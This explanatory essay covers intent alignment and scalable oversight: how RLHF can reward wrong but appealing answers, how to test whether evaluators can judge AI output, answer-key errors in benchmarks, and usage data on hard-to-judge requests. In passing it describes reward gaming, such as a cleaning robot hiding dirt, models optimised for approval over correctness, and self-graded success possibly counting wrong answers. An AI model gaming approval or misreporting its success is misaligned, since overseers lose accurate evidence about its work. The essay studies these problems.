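# Aligning AI with user intent when people cannot judge the answers

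## What it means to follow an intent that nobody can check

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants. Companies that build AI models work towards this largely by showing people the models' answers, asking which ones are good, and training the models to produce more like those. This method depends on people being able to tell which answers are good, and sometimes they can't. A user may ask for a summary of a book she hasn't read, a security review of code in a language she doesn't know, or, in the extreme case, an argument in physics that no physicist can follow. A request is hard to judge when the people available to evaluate the answer cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, even with the tools they have.

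### Trying and succeeding

The definition comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Other researchers use "alignment" for broader goals, and Christiano later settled on the term "intent alignment" for his narrower goal.

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect because they know too little about the world, or foresee one without realizing that their employer would hate it. In his example, the assistant goes to buy apples because they think the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behavior because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. Better information would make the assistant better at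 the job but no more aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider asking first, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and could misjudge that too.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because "trying" is hard to define. A trained system is not necessarily trying to do whatever its training rewarded, just as evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness but few people have that as their motive. He finds "what H wants" even harder to pin down. Some readers of the essay objected instead that the definition counts serious failures as mere incompetence. For example, an AI that sincerely means to help could still persuade its user of a false moral theory.

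The definition makes alignment hard for a supervisor to check, because she sees only answers and has to infer motives. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake, and a system that is pursuing something else, such as her approval, may still give right answers. If she can tell which answers are wrong, she can at least look for a pattern in the errors, such as whether they always flatter her. When she can't judge the answers, she loses her evidence about success and much of her evidence about intent.

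### How ratings become behavior

The standard way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the general scheme. For a chatbot it runs roughly like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A rater says which answer is better.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score.
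4. The chatbot answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A reward model saves a great deal of labor. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than anyone could watch, and the reward model scores most of them in the rater's place. The rater also doesn't need to know how to do the task, only how to recognize a good result. The algorithm identifies which choices led to that result.

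Everything therefore rests on step 2. In the usual version of step 3, developers fit the scores *r* so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Whether A is correct appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose A is right, B is wrong but reads better, and raters pick B 70% of the time. The best fit gives B a score that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than A's, and step 4 then pushes the chatbot towards answers like B. Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help, because it only estimates the 0.85 more precisely. (If the raters were guessing at random, the gap would be zero and the pair would teach the chatbot nothing. That is wasteful, but it does less harm than raters who all err in the same direction.)

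For years step 2 was mostly sound. In the July talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that people hired to review chatbot responses could usually tell whether a response was good. He expected this to end as models became smarter than their raters.

### Four reasons an answer can be hard to judge

Answers can be hard to judge for several different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Four kinds of difficulty matter most to a supervisor, because she can do different things about each.

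The answer, or the material behind it, may take too long to read. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists book summaries, a common example, among the tasks where people struggle to evaluate an AI. Anyone who reads the book can judge the summary, but if reading takes ten hours and training needs 10,000 ratings, the developer has to pay for 100,000 hours of reading, about fifty years of full-time work. The obstacle is cost, so a developer with enough money can overcome it. Apparently for this reason, one commenter on the LessWrong essay expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard ones.

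Other answers require expertise that the evaluator lacks. A patient could study an AI's interpretation of her scan for a week and still be unable to judge it unless she learned radiology, while a radiologist might need only a few minutes.

Some answers can be judged only later, when their consequences show. A weather forecast is hard to judge on the day it is made but easy to check a week later, so a developer who keeps the forecasts can score them and train on the scores. The same is true of sales predictions and code that runs in production. Much advice, however, can't be judged soon enough for this to be useful. Experts can still disagree years later about whether a research program was a good idea. Waiting for the outcome can also be dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that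 nobody can safely test a very capable AI by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.

Finally, an answer may depend on concepts that no human has, though this is still mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues expect that as AI agents take over research on AI safety, their reports will increasingly use unfamiliar concepts, and that people may be unable to follow some of the arguments at all. A small precedent is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. According to Leike and colleagues, no human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Because a game of Go has a winner, people could learn that AlphaGo had played well before they understood how. They would have no such clear result for judging an equally strange recommendation on economic policy.

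Real requests combine these difficulties. A shop owner who asks an AI to rewrite her inventory software gets code that is too long for her to check and outside her expertise, and some of its bugs show up only at the year-end stocktake.

### Beyond the user, or beyond anyone

The radiologist in the scan example can routinely check an answer that the person asking cannot. For some other requests, nobody can check the answer.

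If an expert can judge the answer, then it is possible to obtain ground truth, meaning a correct verdict that somebody has established independently of the evaluator in question. The user then has to find an expert and pay for her time, and a second opinion is a good remedy. Researchers like such tasks too. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) bases its experimental design on tasks that specialists can do and unaided non-specialists can't. The non-specialists try to supervise an unreliable model, and the researchers measure how well they did against the known answers.

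When a request is beyond every human's ability to judge, nobody can test the supervisors, because there is no one to give a second opinion and no answer key. As Leike said in his talk, such tests need experts whose labels are better than the supervisors' own, and at some stage there will be no such experts.

In January 2026 Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that models were not yet really superhuman and that his team could still read and understand their outputs. He called this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks, he expects a lot of current practice to feel like improving a test score when you can't look at the test and don't fully trust it. He was describing the models of that time and alignment researchers reading transcripts, who are much better placed than an ordinary user. For the ordinary user,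 the line that matters day to day is between what she can judge and what a specialist could.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks also differ in how clear their standard of success is. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place them on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

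Whether a task is fuzzy is a separate question from whether it is hard to judge. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy by this definition, since nobody can write down exactly what makes an image an image of a bus, but people do it at a glance. A 300-page proof is crisp, even though most people cannot check a line of it.

The worst cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without supporting evidence that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of the best physicists of 1880, rating answers about light, would have agreed with one another and been wrong. Bowkis and colleagues write that on tasks like this "human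 approval does not indicate correctness", and the formula above shows what a reward model would learn from such a panel's ratings. Later experiments exposed the physicists' mistake, but a rater working through a queue of answers gets no such correction.

Crisp tasks also tend to contain fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues mention automated red teaming, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Part of the work is running tests and counting failures, but a person or model also has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A supervisor who checks only the count misses these judgments, which are the part most likely to be wrong.

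Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team focused its supervision research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 but made little progress. They didn't really know why. Their best guess was that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels, which would leave their techniques nothing to improve.

### Checking an answer and producing one

The main reason for hope is that checking is often easier than doing. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume in their scheme that, for many tasks we care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" might mean that it takes less labor or fewer insights. They compare this to computational complexity theory, which studies problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly even where nobody knows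 a quick way to find them. If the assumption holds, people can train an AI to do things they couldn't do themselves.

Whether an answer is easier to check than to produce depends on the task. Jason Wei gives several examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, finding an answer can mean going through hundreds of websites, while confirming a proposed answer often takes a few direct searches. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing your own. For some tasks, checking takes much longer than answering. Someone can write in seconds that a supplement adds five years to people's lives, but testing that claim would take decades.

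Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception to their claim that evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one. A client told only "yes, this contract is enforceable" can check the answer only by working it out herself. They argue that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. This seems right for crisp questions, where each step of the explanation can be checked. The argument is weaker for fuzzy questions, where an explanation may persuade the evaluator even if it is wrong, because she may have no independent way to tell a sound argument from an appealing one.

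### The particle accelerator

When people cannot check an AI's recommendation at all, they can either accept it and see whether it turns out well, or refuse it because they don't understand it. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a particular design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow.

Refusing may be prudent for a single accelerator, but as a standing rule it means permanently giving up whatever an AI could offer that lies beyond human understanding, and some of that may be very valuable. Signing off means judging the AI by results alone. Christiano sees serious safety problems in training an AI that way, for example by rewarding it for the profits of a company it runs and ignoring how it makes them. Results also come late, so the accelerator's owners would learn whether the argument was sound only after paying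 for the machine.

He would prefer a third course, in which people get enough help to see why a proposal is good before they approve it. Research on this is called scalable oversight. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which used it for a more modest problem. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an office, and its owner could judge the work properly by inspecting it for a few hours, but she can't do that for every training example. So the developer relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that signal may sweep the mess under the rug. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were using the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, where a few hours of inspection might not be enough.

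Proposals since then include AI critics that point out flaws to the evaluator and debates between two AIs in front of a human judge. They have shown some progress in limited settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

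## Finding out whether people can judge an answer

Critics and debates take time and money, and a supervisor needs them only for answers that people can't judge unaided. A good way to find out whether people can judge is to test them on answers that somebody else has already checked. Asking them whether they feel able to judge is less reliable, because a wrong answer that has convinced them feels just like a right one.

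### Setting up the test

1. Fix who judges, how long they have and what tools they can use. Nobody can say whether "people" can judge a piece of code without knowing whether they are programmers, whether they have five minutes or a day, and whether they can run it.
2. Collect answers with known ground truth, some right and some wrong, and hide the verdicts from the evaluators.
3. Ask the evaluators to approve or reject each answer and to say how sure they are. Count the share of wrong answers they approve, which is the false approval rate, and the share of right answers they reject.
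4. Compare confidence with accuracy. When an evaluator says she is 90% sure, she should be right about nine times in ten.
5. Repeat with harder requests. If she approves wrong answers as often as right ones, her approval tells the user nothing.

Step 2 is usually the hardest. Leike describes several sources of ground truth. In one experiment at OpenAI, researchers took programs that had already passed or failed a set of tests and asked people to find the flawed ones without running any code. Researchers can also pay better experts for the verdicts, as in the sandwiching experiments that test methods of supervision. Or they can plant an error in an answer. Even if they don't know whether the original was good, the altered version is almost certainly worse.

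Leike warns that results with planted errors depend heavily on which errors people plant, and that natural-looking errors are hard to make. AI models also make mistakes that people might not think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI agent that builds a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose to the model being tested. An evaluator who catches every planted error may still miss errors like this one, so the collection should include real mistakes by the model she will be supervising.

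The test also needs many wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, only ten of a hundred answers are wrong. If an evaluator approves four of those ten, the measured false approval rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If the evaluator approves forty of a hundred wrong answers, the interval narrows to roughly 30% to 50%.

People who can judge one model's answers may not be able to judge the next model's. In another OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people judged solutions to grade-school math problems, which were so easy that the researchers had to impose a 45-second time limit. As the researchers trained the model purely to get the right answer, people became less accurate at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. The problems were no harder than before, so a supervisor should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

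### What an approval is worth

Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. How much to trust her approval depends on what share of the answers were right.

| | 70 of 100 answers are right | 30 of 100 answers are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers she approves | 63 | 27 |
| Wrong answers she approves | 12 | 28 |
| All answers she approves | 75 | 55 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 84% | 49% |

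On the harder requests, where the model is right only 30% of the time, an answer she has approved is about as likely to be wrong as right. She judges exactly as well as before, but there are more wrong answers for her to let through. In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right, and she approves a share *a* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, then

P(right, given that she approves) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

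Her approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*f*, here 0.9/0.4 or 2.25. That helps when the odds start at 7 to 3, but it only brings odds of 3 to 7 up to about even. If an evaluator also approved 90% of right answers but only 5% of wrong ones, her approval would multiply the odds by 18, and about 89% of the answers she approved would be right even on the harder requests.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. On the harder requests, the first evaluator gives the correct verdict on 69 answers out of 100, while someone who rejected every answer without reading it would get 70 right.

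The example is also optimistic, because harder requests will often raise the false approval rate too. If that rate rose to 60%, she would approve 69 of the 100 harder answers, and only 39% of those would be right. A supervisor who looked only at the number of approvals would see 69 instead of 55 and might think the answers had improved.

### How well experts judge AI work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how often professionals agree about AI work in their own fields, using 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was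 one minus the difference between their scores.

The professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on average. Coin flips would give 50%, so they were less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, and less often when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. When other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human expert, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in about 23% of ratings.

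Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from a human's. Chance explains part of this, because two graders who each picked the human's work nine times in ten, without opening a file, would still agree 82% of the time.

These figures are not false approval rates, because GDPval has no answer key. Graders could weigh style and layout as well as correctness, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. Two graders with different priorities can therefore disagree without either making a mistake. The blinding was also imperfect, because graders could recognize a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

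GDPval reports that reviewing a piece of AI work took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes for an expert to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that experts who tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task themselves when it fell short would work only 1.12 times as fast as experts without it. This estimate doesn't account for the harm from any catastrophic mistake.

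Mathematics is a cleaner case, since a proof is either valid or not. Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave GPT-5 five unsolved problems from their own specialty, a branch of optimization. They supplied one or two relevant papers for each problem but no hints, then examined the proofs in detail. Three were nearly correct, and one of these refuted one of their conjectures. The other two were wrong but "initially appeared plausible and even convincing" to Feldman and Karbasi, who have published on these questions.

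The mistakes were ordinary. In one of the false proofs, GPT-5 removed two items from a set at every step but counted as if it had removed one. After *i* steps, a set of *k* items has *k* − 2*i* left, but the proof relied on *k* − *i*. This proof also came with a list of "sanity checks", including a claim that the argument reproduced a published result in a simpler case. Feldman and Karbasi were not sure that claim was true. The other proof applied a tool to a class of functions for which it doesn't work.

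Two false proofs and two readers are far too few to estimate how often experts miss errors, and these readers did eventually catch them. The study is better evidence about the time limit in step 1, because the same experts could have reached the wrong verdict after a quick read and the right one after a long read. Checking took so much work that they covered only five problems and one model. Models have become better at mathematics since GPT-5, so the number of proofs it got wrong now matters less than how convincing those proofs were.

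### Errors in the answer key

Ground truth usually comes from people as well, and they can get it wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that developers use to compare models. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, each of which should have a single, unambiguous answer. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's makers (the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors) write that they did not expect reviewers to verify the full solutions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

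The makers also accepted only questions that leading models had failed, with some allowance for lucky guesses. This keeps the exam hard, but a model also "fails" a question when its answer is right and the official answer is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of wrong official answers then rises from 5% to about 21%.

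FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. When published research contradicts an answer, that is strong evidence against it but not proof, especially for this exam, which deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments.

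The exam's makers got lower figures. They had students from leading US universities fully solve 200 questions, then discussed the errors with the question writers until they reached consensus. They fixed similar questions elsewhere in the exam and repeated the exercise on another 200. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one reviewer's disagreement was enough to count against a question.

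The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project from Alibaba, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after going through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question, its official answer and its solution, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The project confirmed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 using corrections proposed by two independent teams of experts, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the repairs concerned notation or the written solution, so the 1,832 repaired or unsettled questions did not all have wrong answers. Among the questions that failed the first check, about half of the official answers were valid.

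One question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than always, because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer might still defend the original answer, so the experts may have disagreed mainly about how to interpret the question.

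Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer the auditors had changed. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank by more than half. So a good part of its apparent overconfidence may have come from the key. (Some of the improvement may be circular, because the auditors used models' answers as evidence when looking for faulty questions.)

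The same thing can happen to a human evaluator. If 15 of the 100 answers that a key marks wrong are actually right, an evaluator who makes no mistakes will approve those 15 and appear to have a false approval rate of 15%. Before blaming the evaluator, a supervisor should have someone recheck the items on which a competent person disagrees with the key.

### Agreement does not show that experts are right

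Agreement between graders doesn't by itself show that they are usually right. Suppose two graders give yes-or-no verdicts and make mistakes independently. They will agree on about 70% of answers, much like the professionals in GDPval, whether each is right 82% of the time or only 18% of the time.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two people disagree about whether an answer is right or wrong, one of them must be mistaken, so if they disagree on 30% of answers, their average error rate is at least 15%. When they agree, both could be mistaken, so agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their errors on those answers.

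Experts don't make mistakes independently, because they share textbooks, assumptions and gaps in their reading, as the nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the aether did. In several cases during the review of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer knew of something decisive, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed, so a majority vote would have overruled that reviewer.

Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a model for human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A second reviewer with the same background will then tend to miss what the first one missed. On the harder requests in the worked example, an answer the evaluator approves has a 49% chance of being right. Approval from a colleague with the same two rates raises that chance to about 68% if the colleague's errors are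 independent, but leaves it at 49% if the colleague makes exactly the same mistakes.

### Signs that an evaluator is out of her depth

Everyday use has no answer key, but a supervisor can slip a few answers with known errors into an evaluator's queue. The clearest warning sign is that the evaluator approves these answers. The other signs below are rules of thumb suggested by the evidence above, and a supervisor should treat them as reasons to run the full test.

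An evaluator's approval rate should normally fall as requests get harder, because the model gets more of them wrong. In the worked example, it fell from 75% to 55% even though she approved many more bad answers. If it doesn't fall at all, either the model handles the harder requests just as well or she has stopped noticing its mistakes. She may also be missing mistakes if she is equally confident in every verdict.

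If an evaluator can say only that an answer is clear, thorough and well laid out, she may not have judged whether it is correct. The supervisor can ask her which step is most likely to be wrong and how she checked it. GDPval's graders had to justify their rankings, which let the researchers separate complaints about formatting from complaints about accuracy.

It also helps to give her some of the same answers again with much more time. If many verdicts change, as Feldman and Karbasi's impressions of the two false proofs did, the original time limit was too short. If none change, she may have had enough time, or she may lack knowledge that rereading won't supply, so a specialist should look at a sample.

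## Estimating how common hard-to-judge requests are

Testing an evaluator properly takes a lot of work, so a supervisor will want to know how many requests call for it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what share of AI requests are hard to judge. AI companies do publish detailed statistics on what people ask for. These narrow the range somewhat, but each measures something that only partly overlaps with being hard to judge.

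The share of hard-to-judge requests also depends on who is judging. Nearly all the available data concern ordinary users, so they help somewhat in estimating how often users cannot judge an answer, but very little in estimating how often specialists could not.

### Anthropic's usage statistics

The richest source is the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million chat conversations from one week of November 2025 and a million exchanges over the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one rather than reading them themselves. The averages for the chat conversations were as follows.

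| Claude's estimate | All chat conversations | Software development | Everyday personal tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Time a professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time the task took with Claude | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 15 minutes |
| User could have done the task alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
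| Decisions left to Claude (1 = none, 5 = extreme) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude succeeded | 67% | 61% | 78% |

The most useful estimate here is of whether users could have done the task alone. Claude judged that they couldn't in 12% of conversations. People who can do a task can usually judge the result if they have time, so many of the requests that need expertise the user lacks should fall within that 12%. The 12% will also include many requests that are easy to judge, since checking a result is often easier than producing it. Some of the other 88% will be hard to judge because the user has too little time.

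Let *x* be the share of the 12% that the user can't judge, and *y* the share of the 88% that she could judge in principle but not in the time she has. Then

share that users can't judge = 0.12*x* + 0.88*y*.

Nobody has measured *x* or *y*. If *x* is between a quarter and three quarters and *y* is between 1% and 10%, the share is between about 4% and 18%. These inputs are guesses, so the range is uncertain too. Lack of time could matter as much as lack of expertise, because raising *y* from 1% to 10% adds about eight percentage points, while raising *x* from a quarter to three quarters adds six.

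There is some reason to think *y* isn't tiny. By Claude's estimates, people spent about 8% as long on a task with Claude as a professional would have needed without it, including the time spent writing prompts. The professionals in OpenAI's GDPval study took 27% of the original working time just to review the AI's work. The tasks were different, and many chat answers need little review, but 8% of a three-hour task is only about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to check the work.

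### What schooling and success rates can show

Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded on 66% of chat tasks whose prompts required a college education to understand, compared with 70% of tasks whose prompts were below high-school level. At face value, Claude fails only slightly more often on requests that take much more education to understand.

But Claude also decided which conversations were successes, and it may have counted wrong answers that looked right. Suppose Claude gets 75% of the easier tasks right and 50% of the harder ones. In both groups it counts 90% of its right answers as successes, but it also counts 10% of its wrong answers on the easier tasks and 42% on the harder ones. The measured success rates would then be exactly 70% and 66%, and a real drop of 25 points would look like a drop of four. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures can't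 rule it out.

Appel and colleagues compared the classifications with a human researcher's on a small set of chats that users had submitted with feedback. They describe the measures as accurate in direction but warn against treating any of them as exact. For hard-to-judge requests, agreement with a human reader is weak support, because a researcher reading a transcript from someone else's field may be fooled by the same answers.

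The schooling needed to understand a prompt is also a poor measure of how hard the answer is to judge. The question "is this mole dangerous?" is easy to read, but answering it from a photograph takes medical training. A biologist who asks Claude to cut her abstract to 150 words sends a prompt that few people can follow, but she can judge the result in a minute.

More sophisticated prompts tend to get more sophisticated responses. Across 117 countries, the average years of schooling needed to understand prompts and responses had a correlation of 0.925, and the figure for US states was almost the same. Anthropic (2026) reported a correlation of 0.87 across individual conversations in its June edition, so it now seems less likely that the averages hide many people who got answers far too advanced for them. Responses needed about one more year of schooling than prompts. The gap was widest where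 users described something to build, such as graphics (2.6 years) or games (1.9), and close to zero for academic papers. Some of the gap may be stylistic, since people type tersely and Claude answers in polished prose.

So most users probably get answers they can read, but reading an answer is only the first step in judging it, as Feldman and Karbasi found with GPT-5's false proofs.

### Usage during 2026

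The next edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, used conversations from February. Chat prompts had become slightly simpler. The schooling needed to understand them fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a professional would need to do the tasks fell by about two minutes. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Some programming also moved from chat to the API, and so out of the chat averages. At the same time, users left more decisions to Claude, and Claude judged that people could do slightly fewer of the tasks without AI.

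The number of requests that people can't judge can rise even when the average falls. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are hard to judge one year and 30 of 2,500 the next. The share has dropped from 2% to 1.2%, but the number has risen by half. The March figures fit this pattern, but they don't establish it. New users were more likely to check sports scores or ask what food to serve at a party. With each extra year since signing up, users' prompts needed almost one more year of schooling to understand. People may take on harder tasks as they gain experience, but it may also be that early users were more technical, or that people with simpler needs stopped using Claude.

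The June edition sorted conversations by what Claude produced, both in chat and in Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer office tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). When the output was an academic paper, 15% of conversations were at PhD level. Prompts for guidance took fewer than ten years of schooling to understand.

Everyday requests can still be hard to judge. Medical questions and investment advice were among the topics that made up a larger share of people's conversations on weekends. A supervisor who looked for hard-to-judge requests only among PhD-level ones would miss a user asking in plain English whether to move her savings.

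### How much scientists ask and check

OpenAI (2026) counted almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users, and the monthly number had grown by nearly 50% in a year. If ChatGPT users sent 10 billion messages a week in total, these would make up less than 0.1%. Even with the right total, this share wouldn't measure how common hard-to-judge requests are, because a physicist can often judge an answer about physics, and the count leaves out all questions on ordinary topics whose answers the sender can't judge.

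How often scientists follow up on an answer is more informative. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

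That last result is encouraging because it suggests that scientists give more attention to the answers that need it. The two thirds of requests without a follow-up are harder to interpret. A scientist may have run the code on her own machine, read the answer and found it good, or simply moved on, and the chat log would look the same in each case.

Scientists report that checking has become a constraint. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also reported substantial demand for verification of its output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

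### Longer tasks and unread output

Requests are also harder to judge when they involve longer tasks, and AI can now do much longer tasks than it could a year ago. The usual measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR gives a model tasks that people have also done and finds how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

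Appel and colleagues calculated a similar measure from real use. On the API, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at about 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell so slowly that they had to extend the fitted line to about 19 hours to reach 50%. METR's own figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the data, was about two hours.

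Two things probably explain much of the difference. Chat users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. They also choose what to ask, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the results that they bring tasks they are more confident will work. METR's models have to attempt every task in the test. So the 19-hour figure doesn't show that Claude would succeed half the time on any 19-hour task a user might give it. The same selection affects any estimate of how common hard-to-judge requests are, because request logs omit questions people decided not to ask.

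METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon is now about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

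Extending that line can't tell us how many requests people will be unable to judge. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) January test set took eight hours or more, so evidence about long tasks was limited before the update added more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time. Time horizons also count only tasks whose results someone or something can score.

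The models did worse on the update's tasks that depend on judgment. They designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are fuzzy, but they weren't necessarily hard for experts to judge, since METR's staff evidently felt able to judge the designs.

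How much of this longer work do people look at? The best data come from Anthropic's study of its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the hours worked by AI agents in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours six to one. They also calculated how long people would need merely to read what their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures for one week of agent use, at 250 words a minute:

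| Department | Hours of reading |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours. An engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading would get through about 2% of the text.

People probably don't need to read most of that text. Agents write down their intermediate steps, and an engineer may be able to judge a program by running it. But she then relies on her tests, or on another AI's summary, to show her the important parts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic was spent waiting for a person's input. So people are still involved, and their attention limits the work. The share of interactive sessions that employees spent managing agents rose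 from 10% to 22%.

### Whether these requests will stay rare

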